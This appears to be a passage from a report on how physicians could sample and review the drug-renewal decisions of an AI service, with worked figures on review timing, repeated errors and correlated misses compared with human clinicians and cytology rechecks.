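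Chart review might help in ways other than finding errors. A clinician may take more care knowing that a physician could read any chart, and regular review gives the two of them a reason to talk. Utagawa and colleagues similarly suggest that a 10% recheck in cytology may help people stay attentive during monotonous work. The possibility of a check won't make an AI model take more care with a patient, but it might make the company that builds it more careful if a bad result would send the model back to an earlier phase.

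A fixed maximum is also a bad rule to copy. If Mississippi's limit applied to an AI service with 20,000 renewals a month, physicians would read 0.1% of them. Georgia's approach would suit an AI service better. Physicians could review every renewal of a blood thinner and a random share of the others.

### When one system repeats the same mistake

Suppose a nurse practitioner and an AI system each wrongly treat two drugs as safe together every time, and 1 patient in 1,000 takes both drugs. The table compares the two when physicians review a random 10% of decisions and always recognise the error.

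| | Nurse practitioner | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisions a month** | 400 | 200,000 |
| **Patients affected each month** | 0.4 | 200 |
| **Average number affected before one is in the sample** | 10 | 10 |
| **Average time until then** | 25 months | 1.5 days |

Sampling finds the AI's fault about 500 times sooner than the nurse practitioner's, but this helps only if physicians review the sample as it accumulates. If they wait until the end of the month, the AI's fault will have affected about 200 patients before any review, while the nurse practitioner's will most likely have affected none. For a large AI service, the delay before review can therefore matter more than the percentage reviewed. Reading 2% of decisions every day would find this fault after it had affected about 50 patients on average, which is much better than reading 10% once a month.

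Finding one AI error can also help more patients than finding one human error. When a cytotechnologist overlooks a few abnormal cells late in the afternoon, correcting that slide does not help other women whose slides were misread for unrelated reasons. A company that finds a repeated AI error can trace the other patients it affected, as described earlier, including those among the 90% whose files no physician read.

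Sampling an AI system is also more efficient because every review tests the same model. If a laboratory spreads 1,000 rechecks over 20 cytotechnologists, each gets 50, and finding no errors in those 50 rules out only an error rate above about 6% for that worker. Finding no errors in 1,000 reviews of a single AI model would rule out a rate above 0.3%. That limit applies to the average across all drugs, so drug groups still need separate attention, much as individual workers do in a laboratory.

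Some AI errors don't repeat, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and a blurred photograph of a pill bottle may cause an error only once. When a reviewer finds a mistake, the company should rerun the case several times, along with close variations. If the mistake keeps appearing, the company needs to look for other patients it affected. If the mistake doesn't recur, it is more like a human lapse, and the sample will have found only a small share of such errors.

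Repeat checks also protect patients less when the same AI does them all. CDC calculates that if a laboratory misses 25% of abnormal smears, a woman with a lesion who is tested three years in a row has a 1.6% chance (0.25³) of having it missed every time, provided that the misses are independent. If one AI system read all three smears and missed the lesion for the same reason each year, that chance could stay close to 25%. Similarly, an AI that wrongly renews a patient's drug can repeat the error every 90 days. Utah limits how long this can continue by capping the number of refills before the patient must see a clinician. A company could shorten that period by sending every second or third renewal for the riskier drugs to a physician, whatever the AI recommends.
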